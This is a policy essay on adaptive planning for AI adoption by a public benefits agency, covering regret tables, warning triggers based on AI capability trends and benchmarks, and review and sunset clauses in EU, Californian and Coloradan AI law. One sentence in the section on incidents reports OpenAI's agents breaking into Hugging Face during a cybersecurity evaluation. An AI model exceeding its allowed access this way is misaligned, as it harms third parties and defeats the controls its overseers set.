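A plan that can change needs to set the order of its changes. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) base this order on tipping points, the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objective. The date when an action reaches its tipping point is its sell-by date, which differs from scenario to scenario.

The Thames Estuary 2100 project had to prepare London and the rest of the estuary for a rising sea. Engineers can calculate how far the water must rise before a given wall is too low, but they don't know when it will. Planners can therefore tie the next step to the water level and move the date as evidence comes in, though they also have to allow for construction time. The Thames planners used decision trees to work out how an early choice would affect later ones, and Haasnoot and colleagues cite the estuary as a place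 that already had an adaptive plan.

To build pathways, planners define success, compare it with where current policy would lead, and list actions that could close the gap. For each scenario, they estimate when each action would stop being good enough (its sell-by date), and they discard the actions that don't work. They join the rest into sequences, with each action starting when the previous one reaches that tipping point. The result looks like a metro map, with a change of line at each tipping point. Planners choose two to four preferred routes and add signposts, triggers and backup actions. The finished plan lists what to do now, including anything needed to keep later routes open.

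Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the lower Rhine in the Netherlands. They defined success as no floods, enough fresh water for 100 years with shortages about once a decade, and no harm to nature. In their scenarios, the sea rises by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 and the Dutch population changes from 16 million to either 12 or 24 million. They estimated that the existing policy would last about 30 years, and that improvements could add about ten more.

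The exercise also showed that someone planning only for floods could easily rule out some of the best options for supplying fresh water without noticing. As the sea rises, the Dutch could let the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a dam, rise with it and build higher dikes, or they could hold the lake at its present level with powerful pumps. Either would prevent floods, but choosing the pumps would give up the extra water that a higher lake could store for droughts.

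Haasnoot and colleagues call this a first tentative test. They made many simplifying assumptions, including that climate and society would change at a steady rate, and relied on expert judgement for some of the sell-by dates. The test shows that planners can draw such a map, but not that a government would follow it for decades.

The benefits agency could draw a much smaller one. Its present policy, in which caseworkers decide every claim, reaches a tipping point when the backlog delays decisions past the legal deadline. After that, the agency could hire more caseworkers, let software draft decisions, or let software settle the simple claims. The five-year contract lets it start using software drafts at once but closes most of the other routes until 2031, while a one-year pilot keeps them open.

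### A regret table for the benefits agency

To see whether keeping those routes open is worth the money, the agency can compare what each option would yield in each future. The figures in this table are illustrative and show net benefits in millions of pounds, with regret in brackets. Regret is how much less an option yields in a given future than the best option for that future.

| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
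|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year contract | −20 (20) | 40 (0) | −10 (45) | 45 |
| One-year pilot with exit | −2 (2) | 28 (12) | 35 (0) | 12 |
| Waiting | 0 (0) | 0 (40) | 5 (30) | 40 |

The contract is best if progress continues, because the agency gets a low price for five years. The pilot yields less in that future because the supplier charges more for the right to leave. If progress is fast, the pilot lets the agency move to a better system after a year, while the contract keeps it on an obsolete one. The best yields in the three futures are 0, 40 and 35, and regret is measured from those.

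Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which requires no probabilities. Here that option is the pilot, with a largest regret of 12, against 40 for waiting and 45 for the contract. The rule is cautious, but less so than comparing the options only by their worst yields, which would favour waiting. Waiting never loses money but would give up £40 million if progress continued.

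With probabilities, the pilot can lose. Call the chances of slow, continued and fast progress s, c and f. The contract does £12 million better than the pilot if progress continues, £18 million worse if it is slow, and £45 million worse if it is fast. So the contract has the higher expected value when:

12c > 18s + 45f

If slow and fast progress are equally likely, each has a chance of (1 − c)/2, and the condition becomes 12c > 31.5(1 − c). The contract is then the better choice when c is above 31.5/43.5, or about 72%. This threshold depends on how likely slow progress is relative to fast progress. It would be 60% if fast progress were impossible and about 79% if slow progress were impossible.

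An official who is 75% confident in continued progress, with the rest evenly split, should therefore prefer the contract if she cares only about the average outcome. But its expected advantage over the pilot is only about £1.1 million, and it carries a one-in-eight chance of leaving her £45 million worse off. She would also have trouble defending the 75%, given how much forecasters disagree about AI. If she could defend 90%, the contract's advantage would rise to £7.65 million, and the pilot would look like an expensive precaution.

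### Applying the methods to AI policy

Some people have started applying these ideas to AI, though mostly in theory. One practical example is the UK health department's adaptation of the government scenarios, published in June 2026. The department extended three of them further into the future and examined what each would mean for patients, staff, equity and the health and care systems. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others about whether the scenarios were credible and complete, and revised them in response. These interviews tested the scenarios more than the policies. The published account reports no decision that the department changed as a result, so it provides no evidence yet that the exercise improved the department's decisions.

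Xavier proposes a fuller procedure for public bodies, which he calls adaptive risk management. An agency would monitor what AI can do and sort its uses by type of risk, by sector and by how easily it could reverse an error. Wrongly refusing housing benefit would count as hard to reverse, because a tenant may lose her home before she wins her appeal. Stricter controls, such as independent review or suspension, would start automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appeared. The agency would also use several safeguards at once, redesign the work around the software, and review everything every three or six months.

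This is untested, but it would make a useful checklist for running the agency's system after signing. It is less useful for deciding what to sign, because it has no step for comparing options and an agency could follow most of it under either the contract or the pilot.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies robust decision making to a problem no single organisation can solve. AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and contain much less about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha wants a public authority to keep a library of scenarios and have each of these organisations file its response in advance, including what would make it act and what resources it would commit. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts, such as two hospitals relying on the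 same backup supplier.

Nobody would need to agree on how likely each scenario was, which is the main attraction of robust decision making. However, Mengesha proposes the registry without testing it. Mengesha also expects companies to resist, because a written plan reveals the trade-offs they would make and limits their flexibility. The paper suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing or government contracts, and making organisations forfeit a bond if they don't act as promised.

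### The choice depends on what is on the list

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody should choose can change which of the other options wins. Suppose a salesman also offers the benefits agency a ten-year deal to automate everything, which would yield −60, 80 and −40 in the three futures. Its largest regret is 75, too high for it to be chosen. But it raises the best yield under continued progress from 40 to 80, which raises the pilot's largest regret from 12 to 52. The contract's largest regret is still 45, so the contract now wins, even though the agency has learned nothing new about the contract or the pilot.

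Adding a future can do the same. If a shortage of computing power made AI much more expensive and the supplier honoured its fixed price, the contract might yield 60, the pilot 5 and waiting nothing. The pilot's largest regret would then be 55, and the contract would win again. Such a shortage is plausible. In one of the UK government's scenarios, conflict disrupts supply chains and limits access to computing, although AI prices there stay affordable.

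One reply is to use a rule less sensitive to a single extreme number. Analysts who use robust decision making often count the futures in which an option's regret stays below a tolerable limit. With a limit of £15 million, the pilot passes in all three of the original futures, while the contract and waiting each pass in one. If the ten-year deal is added as an option, the pilot passes in two futures and no other option passes in more than one. If the shortage is added as a fourth future instead, the pilot passes in three of the four and the contract in two. The pilot therefore ranks first in all three cases, although the agency has to justify the limit.

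Expected value avoids the first problem, because the ten-year deal doesn't affect the comparison between the contract and the pilot. It doesn't avoid the second, because an analyst who never thought of a shortage has in effect given it a probability of zero. No rule can make up for a future that is missing from the list, which is a good reason to let outsiders look for what the planners forgot. The agency would do well to use the regret table to find where each option does badly, rather than automatically choosing the option with the smallest number in the last column.

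### AI may change faster than the plan

Adaptive pathways come from water management, where planners may have decades of notice. Planners dealing with AI have much less. Suppose the benefits agency needs 18 months to choose a new supplier through a public tender. The length of tasks AI can complete would grow by a factor of 7 to 70 in that time, given the range of doubling times METR estimated in January 2026. The systems available when the agency signs the contract might be very different from the kind it wrote its requirements for.

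Laws can take even longer. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) points out that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass and will be hard to amend. Mengesha adds that people in nuclear safety and similar fields learned to coordinate over decades of practice, and AI may change too fast to allow that.

Planners can do much of the slow work before they need to switch. The agency could approve several suppliers now, on terms that let it move between them in weeks. It could specify results, such as how many refusals survive an appeal, so that a new kind of software would not make its requirements obsolete. It could start a tender at the first serious sign of trouble and cancel it if the sign proved false. All of this costs money, some of which will be wasted.

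Other changes are hard to speed up. If the agency has dismissed its experienced caseworkers, an agreement signed in advance won't bring back their judgement in a few weeks. The agency has to keep enough of them handling cases from the start, even while the software seems to be doing well and dismissing them looks like an obvious way to save money.

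## Choosing warning signs and the actions they trigger

An agency that has approved other suppliers and kept some caseworkers still has to know when to use them. If it waits until everyone agrees that something is wrong, it will probably be too late. It can avoid that delay by choosing its warning signs, and the values at which somebody must act, before it signs the contract. For example, if caseworkers rewrite more than 30% of the software's drafts for two months in a row, the head of operations might have to stop cutting their posts.

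Scenarios are a good source of signposts. For each scenario, planners can ask what they would notice first if that future were approaching. The Government Office for Science lists early warning among the uses of its own scenarios.

A usable trigger needs a measurement, a value, an owner, an action and a known time to carry it out. "If AI gets much better, we will review the contract" has almost none of these. Without a value, officials will argue about whether a bad month counts. Without an owner, everyone can watch the number rise and assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The time matters because it determines how early the alarm has to come. The benefits agency might write down the following, with illustrative figures:

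| Signpost | Trigger value | Owner | Action | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that caseworkers rewrite | Over 30% for two months | Head of operations | Stop cutting caseworkers' posts | 1 week |
| Refusals overturned on appeal | 21% | Head of appeals | Retrain staff to decide all refusals by hand | 9 months |
| Rival suppliers' price per claim | Half the contract price | Head of procurement | Prepare to change supplier | 6 months |
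| Time horizon of the best AI models | Worked out below | Head of IT security | Replace the payment system | 12 months |

Governments rarely write triggers this precisely. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compared four prominent frameworks from the United States, China and the EU. All four could be revised, but none specified what information should lead to a revision. For instance, it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a type of AI system to its high-risk list.

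Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency tend to fail. That is a fair point about harms nobody has thought of, but officials with complete discretion can always wait for one more study. An agency can limit such delays and still keep some discretion by attaching a modest action to the trigger, such as suspending automated refusals for a month, and leaving the larger decision open.

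The owner also has to decide whether the threshold has been reached, and people can disagree about this even when the threshold is in writing. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

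### How early the trigger has to come

Suppose the agency's security team believes that criminals could break into its old payment system once AI models reach a 40-hour time horizon. Replacing the system takes 12 months. If the agency sets its trigger for starting the replacement at 40 hours, the old system will be exposed for a year.

If an indicator doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a response that takes L months. The agency wants the indicator to reach the danger level only when the response is finished, so:

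trigger × 2^(L/D) = danger level

trigger = danger level / 2^(L/D)

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Trigger | A model above the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | about 12 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, tested March 2026 |
| 4 months | 8 times | 5 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, released November 2025 |
| 89 days | about 17 times | about 2.3 hours | GPT-5, released August 2025 |

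The seven-month figure is METR's trend since 2019, and the 89-day figure is its trend since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the four-month figure as a pace that AI may have reached in 2024, and Newsroom America gives the same rate for METR's chart before the chart's November 2026 update.

An agency that assumes the wrong doubling time will get the wrong amount of notice:

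notice = L × (actual doubling time / assumed doubling time)

If the agency assumes seven months and the true figure is four, it has just under seven months to do a 12-month job. If it assumes four and the true figure is seven, it has 21 months and starts nine months earlier than necessary. The agency can decide which mistake it would rather make without knowing which figure is right. Replacing an old payment system nine months early wastes some money, but being five months late could leave claimants without their benefits.

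Some indicators rise by a fairly steady amount instead of doubling. For these, the trigger is the danger level minus the rise expected while the response is carried out. If the courts are likely to intervene once 30% of refusals are overturned, and the share is rising by one point a month, a nine-month retraining programme has to start when the share reaches 21%.

The response time should also include the time it takes to learn that a warning sign has appeared. METR says a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that publication can come much later. It also skips some models, and in September 2026 its chart still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If measurement and internal approval add two months, and the time horizon doubles every four months, the agency's trigger falls from 5 hours to about 3.5.

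### Why the trend may not hold

The calculation assumes steady growth. METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But METR also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and that small differences in the data can then produce very different estimates of where growth will stop. So the trend would look much the same today whether or not a plateau was coming.

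Some of the past growth may also have been easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI, so a growth rate fitted to models that were crossing that range may be too high for later models.

The estimated trend also depends on the test used to measure it. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That change, which came mostly from the choice of tasks, would lower the payment system's trigger from 3.9 hours to 2.3.

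AI capability can also jump suddenly. Kolt and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 solved over 25% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, where earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. An indicator that jumps like this can pass the trigger and the danger level on the same day. The agency therefore needs some protection in place before the trigger is reached, such as a limit on how much money the payment system can send without a person's approval.

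### When the measurement fails

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. This agency's danger level is 40 hours, so it could not tell from the chart whether that level had been reached. A trigger at 5 hours or 2.3 hours is within the range where the test still works, which is another reason to set triggers early.

The figures are rough even below 16 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from the agency's four-month trigger to far beyond the danger level.

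In June 2026, METR published values of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not consider the figures robust. An agency with a 12-hour trigger would not have acted on the lowest value, but the middle one would have meant that the danger had already arrived.

METR's newer task suite may help with the ceiling. Newsroom America reports that the November 2026 update added more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Kinniment and colleagues still say, however, that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure.

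A new suite can also change a model's estimate when the model itself hasn't changed, which is a problem for triggers based on the old suite. In January, Claude Opus 4.5's estimate rose this way from 289 minutes to 320, enough to cross a five-hour trigger. A trigger should specify the test version and what happens when a new version replaces it. One option is to use both versions for a while and act if either estimate is above the threshold.

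The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context.

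The foundation treats the lower score as the one to use for comparing models. That is sensible for a ranking, but a buyer or an attacker will use whatever software works best, so the higher score may be more relevant if the agency wants to know what a model can do to its payment system.

A benchmark can also turn out to be faulty after people have relied on it for years. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. Its audit of 138 problems that models often failed found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. Flawed tests make scores too low and prior exposure makes them too high, so nobody can simply correct an old score.

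Other indicators miss a whole kind of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further for particular tasks. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though they are almost three years apart. METR's time horizons grew about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone, and a trigger based on perplexity would have missed nearly all of that growth.

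Public indicators also leave out unreleased models. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including internal ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could have claimed that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up with Mythos.

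This matters less to the benefits agency, which can only buy released software, than to a government that wants to know what AI companies are about to release. METR saw the internal evidence only because Anthropic gave it access.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A low trigger causes false alarms, in which the agency acts and the danger never comes. A high one causes missed alarms. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If F is the cost of acting needlessly, M is the extra loss from failing to act when the danger is real, and p is the probability that it is real, then acting is worthwhile when:

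p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the agency can prepare a tender for £1 million and cancel it if the alarm proves false, while needing one and not having it would cost £20 million. The agency should then prepare the tender whenever the chance of needing it is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. If leaving the contract needlessly would cost £10 million, the chance would have to be above 10/(10 + 20), or about 33%, to justify leaving. It therefore makes sense to set a low trigger for cheap preparations and a higher one for leaving the contract, which is hard to undo. Officials also start to ignore alarms after several false ones, an effect the formula leaves out.

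Using several indicators can reduce both kinds of mistake. Imagine three, each of which misses a real danger 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 20% of the time when there is none. If their errors are independent, the results are:

| The agency acts when | Missed alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single indicator reaches its trigger | 20% | 20% |
| Any of the three does | 1% | 49% |
| At least two of the three do | 10% | 10% |
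| All three do | 49% | 1% |

It is better to choose indicators that go wrong for different reasons, but they are hard to find. Three coding benchmarks are likely to share the same faults, so the second and third may add very little. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, which makes it less sensitive to a fault in any one of them, but it would still miss what benchmarks in general fail to capture.

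Data on real use are one alternative. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026. Naam argues that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Such figures are closer to what a buyer needs to know, but AI companies choose what to measure and publish. The benefits agency can collect its own data from a pilot.

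Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, would go further and drop METR's benchmark. He argues that it shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR partly agrees, saying that its tasks are much cleaner than real work and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. Witkin's objection is strong against reading the time horizon as a forecast of unemployment, but weaker against using it as one warning sign among several, because a warning sign only has to rise when the danger does.

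Incidents are harder to explain away than test scores. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI says that the number of workweeks it documented on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September, and that growth sped up significantly after its response to the incident. But by the time an incident can serve as a warning, somebody has usually been harmed. The benefits agency could get earlier warning by counting near misses, such as a wrongful refusal that a caseworker caught before it went out, and by asking other agencies that use the same software to share theirs.

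Forecasts that fail early are another indicator that is easy to track. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reviews their predictions from 14 January 2026 for the rest of that year. A month later, those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative. An agency can learn from its mistakes in the same way, without a benchmark, by writing down what it expects AI to do by a certain date.

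### A monitoring system in use

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a public website for European decision-makers, combines many of these elements. It gives three projections for AI capability over the next 36 months: a plateau (5% probability), continued progress (50%) and acceleration (45%). Four drivers determine which one happens: new AI architectures, agents that can work on their own, AI's contribution to its own development, and robotics. The institute chose drivers that are highly uncertain, affect the speed of progress and leave observable signals.

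Each driver has several signals, and for most signals the site gives a current reading, a direction and a level of confidence. The unit cost of humanoid robots is one signal for robotics. The institute also lists 33 policy measures. It considers 20 worth taking in any of the three futures, and reserves eight for continued or accelerated progress and five for acceleration alone.

The appliedAI Institute uses AI to track signals, find news and write the current readings. It warns that, as a result, "some relevant developments may be missing" and others may be misinterpreted. Human experts review the summaries and the assessments of the projections, most recently on 6 August 2026.

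The warning is justified. After that review, the site still called SWE-bench Verified the gold standard for real-world software engineering, although OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark more than five months earlier. The site used the same 79.2% score on it as evidence for two of the four drivers, so one faulty benchmark could distort both. It also estimated that METR's time horizon doubles about every seven months and projected two-week tasks by 2029. If two weeks means 80 working hours, even that slow rate would take the horizon from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to two weeks by the autumn of 2027.

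Some trigger values are unclear too. The site links the accelerated projection to a SWE-bench score above 95% in one place and above 90% in another. The expert review did not remove these problems, and it is impossible to say whether AI or people introduced them. A small agency could still use the site as a list of things to watch if it checked each reading against the original source and set its own trigger values.

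The list ties each measure to a projection, so some measures are likely to come too late. One of the five reserved for acceleration is a mechanism for responding quickly to unexpected jumps in AI capability, which a government would need before it knew that progress was accelerating. The institute gives acceleration a 45% probability. At that probability, building the mechanism now is worthwhile unless the loss from building it needlessly would be more than about four-fifths of the loss from needing it and not having it.

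## Review dates and expiry clauses in law and policy

A trigger works only if somebody chose the right thing to watch. A date is a cruder safeguard, but it makes people look again even when every indicator seems fine. Besides the sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it, they have three main devices for this:

- A duty to review obliges an official to examine a rule by a set date and report on it.
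- A delegated power lets an executive body change specified details, such as a list or a number, without a new law.
- A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited experiment in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

The main practical difference is what happens if nobody does anything.

| Device | If nobody acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to review | The rule continues | The EU's four-yearly reports on its AI Act |
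| Sunset clause | The rule ends | Colorado's grace period for companies that break its AI law |
| Delegated power | The details stay as they are | The EU's list of high-risk uses of AI |
| Sandbox | The experiment ends and the ordinary rules apply | The national sandboxes under the AI Act |

### The AI Act's review cycle

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and places heavy duties on high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. If the benefits agency were in the EU, its claims software would probably count as high-risk.

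Article 112 of the EU AI Act sets its review dates. Once a year, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must assess whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. It must also report by August 2028 on whether the high-risk list needs entirely new areas, and by August 2029 on the whole Act, then repeat each report every four years. The Commission must propose amendments if it finds them necessary, but the European Parliament and national governments don't have to pass them.

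AI capability could change a great deal between these dates. The table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow at two of the doubling times used earlier.

| Time between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 4 years | 116 times | 4,096 times |

The one-year figures are plausible because growth of this size has already happened. METR's estimates rose about twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a year apart.

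The four-year figures assume that a trend measured over a few years will continue unchanged for four more, so they are not forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, growth of 116 times would give a horizon of about 1,400 hours, or eight months of full-time work. Growth of 4,096 times would give nearly 25 years, and nobody has timed people on tasks that long. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that a rule will still fit after four years, but lawmakers can't use it to decide what to write instead.

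### Changing the details without a new law

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission make some changes itself, because an annual review would achieve little if every change needed new legislation. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if the use falls within an area already on the list and is at least as risky as the uses already there. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk.

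Article 51 covers the largest general-purpose models, whose providers have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can change this threshold.

Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can block any of these changes. The current text of Article 97, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives them three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Even six months is much shorter than the three years it took to pass the Act.

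The Commission's power lasts five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on the power before then, but its first report on the Act as a whole isn't due until August 2029, about three months after the last chance to object.

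The Commission can't use this power to add new areas to the high-risk list or to ban anything. The EU therefore had to legislate in July 2026 to ban AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from December.

Even where the Commission can act, setting a better threshold may not be enough. Kolt and colleagues report that the computing used to train AI models grew four to five times a year, on average, between 2010 and 2024. If the largest models kept growing at that rate, they would use 16 to 25 times as much computing as a fixed threshold two years after reaching it. A category meant for the most advanced models would then include many ordinary ones.

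The threshold can also miss capable models. As Xavier notes, many recent gains came from further training after the initial training, or from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Rules tied only to the scale of training are therefore likely to be incomplete. Raising the threshold would exclude more ordinary models but also miss more capable ones. Article 51 lets the Commission add other indicators, such as benchmarks, but these would bring the measurement problems described earlier.

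A rule that one office can change quickly is also easy to abolish. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included binding reporting requirements. Kolt and colleagues point out that a president can modify or revoke such an order alone, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025. The EU's objection period slows urgent changes but also makes it harder for the Commission to weaken the rules on its own.

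### The Omnibus delay

The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to meet them largely by following technical standards, which Europe's standards bodies had not finished. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, postponed the duties. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
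|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as deciding benefit claims | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

According to the law's preamble, the causes were late standards and guidance, and countries' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Companies also had only draft Commission guidelines on which systems counted as high-risk when the Omnibus appeared, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

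The EU set the original date on the assumption that the standards would be ready. That assumption failed for reasons that had little to do with AI capability, and it was fairly easy to monitor. But the Act had no provision for late standards, so the EU had to pass another law in a hurry.

In November 2025 the Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable. The duties would have started a set number of months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law kept those dates but dropped the condition that the support be ready first.

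Companies can plan around a fixed date, and nobody can postpone it by working slowly. Under the conditional start, firms that help write the standards could have delayed their own obligations by dragging out the work, at least until the latest date. But the new dates, much like the old ones, assume that the supporting measures will be ready on time. According to the preamble, the Commission should have them ready "in due time", but the law again has no fallback if they are late.

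Lawmakers may sometimes be right to fix a date before the standards exist, since the standards might take even longer without a deadline. It would be safer to also decide in advance which duties apply if the standards are late. For instance, a benefits agency could keep records of its software's decisions and let claimants ask for a human review without waiting for a detailed technical standard.

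The delay also weakens the reviews, because the Omnibus postponed the duties without changing the review dates in Article 112. The Commission's August 2028 report can now draw on only eight months of experience with the duties for listed uses, instead of two years. Its August 2029 report on the whole Act will have 20 months instead of three years.

If a company puts a system on the market before the new date in December 2027, the duties don't apply to that system until the company significantly changes its design, and it can keep selling the same model in the meantime. Companies therefore have a reason to release a version before that date and then leave it unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer.

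Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a European agency signs a five-year contract at the end of 2026, that deadline falls in the contract's fourth year, so the contract should specify who pays for the changes needed to comply.

### What sandboxes can teach

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A developer and the authorities agree on a plan, and the developer tests its system for a limited time before putting it on the market. The test may include real-world use. The developer remains liable for any harm, but the authorities don't fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and their guidance in good faith.

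A supplier of claims software might use a sandbox to draft decisions on 500 real applications while caseworkers decide each one independently. The regulator could compare the two sets of decisions to learn which kinds of claim the software gets wrong, then use the results to write guidance for other suppliers.

The EU may not learn much from the sandboxes before the high-risk duties begin, because the Omnibus moved the deadline for opening them from August 2026 to August 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, developers will have only four months to test there before the duties for listed uses apply. The Omnibus also lets the Commission's AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies. This helps firms without large legal departments, but what the EU learns from them may not apply to the largest developers.

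The best-known evidence about sandboxes comes from finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it. This suggests that sandboxes help young companies attract investors. It doesn't show that the regulator wrote better rules afterwards or that customers were safer, which matter more for a benefits agency.

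### California and Colorado

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's Department of Technology must review these definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, and recommend any changes to the legislature. Unlike the European Commission, it can't change the threshold on its own. The annual schedule suits a fast-moving technology, but the definitions won't change if the legislature ignores the recommendations.

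In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other necessities. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026), he asked legislators to revisit it in 2025, before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They couldn't agree on changes in the regular session, and in a special session they agreed only to move the start to June 2026.

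In May 2026, with that date approaching, Colorado's legislators replaced the law. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the change repeals significant portions of the original law and delays it further.

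The legislators therefore changed the law twice before anyone could see how it worked. They may have been right that it was too burdensome, but postponing it gave them more time to negotiate and no evidence of its effects.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. Companies must explain the software's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and, where "commercially reasonable", to have a human reconsider the decision.

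The law also contains a sunset clause. The state's attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before taking it to court, unless the violation can't be corrected or the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This whole provision expires on 1 January 2030.

An expiry date is sensible for leniency toward companies that are learning new rules, since they may need some at first and less three years later. If legislators do nothing, the leniency ends, so companies that want an extension have to argue for it.

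There may be little evidence for that decision. Every January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the office brought, how many companies got time to correct a violation and how many failed to do so. But the reporting duty is part of the provision that expires, so legislators can count on only two reports before the deadline. Afterwards, nobody has to collect the figures that would show whether ending the grace period helped. The reports may also contain little, because the state budgeted $46,190 for the attorney general's department for the first financial year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

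### Whether reviews change anything

In a 2010 survey of US environmental, health and safety regulation, McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for what they call planned adaptation. To qualify, a programme had to both revise its rules when knowledge improved and take steps to produce that knowledge. They found few that did. California's annual review may meet the first condition if the legislature acts on the recommendations, but ordering a review doesn't produce new evidence.

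Air pollution is one of the better cases, though even there reviews can run late. The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The agency revised its standards for airborne particles in 1987 and not again until 1997, after the American Lung Association sued and a court set a deadline. The review led to stricter standards, but it took twice as long as the law allowed. The need for a lawsuit suggests that review duties are easier to neglect when nobody can enforce them in court.

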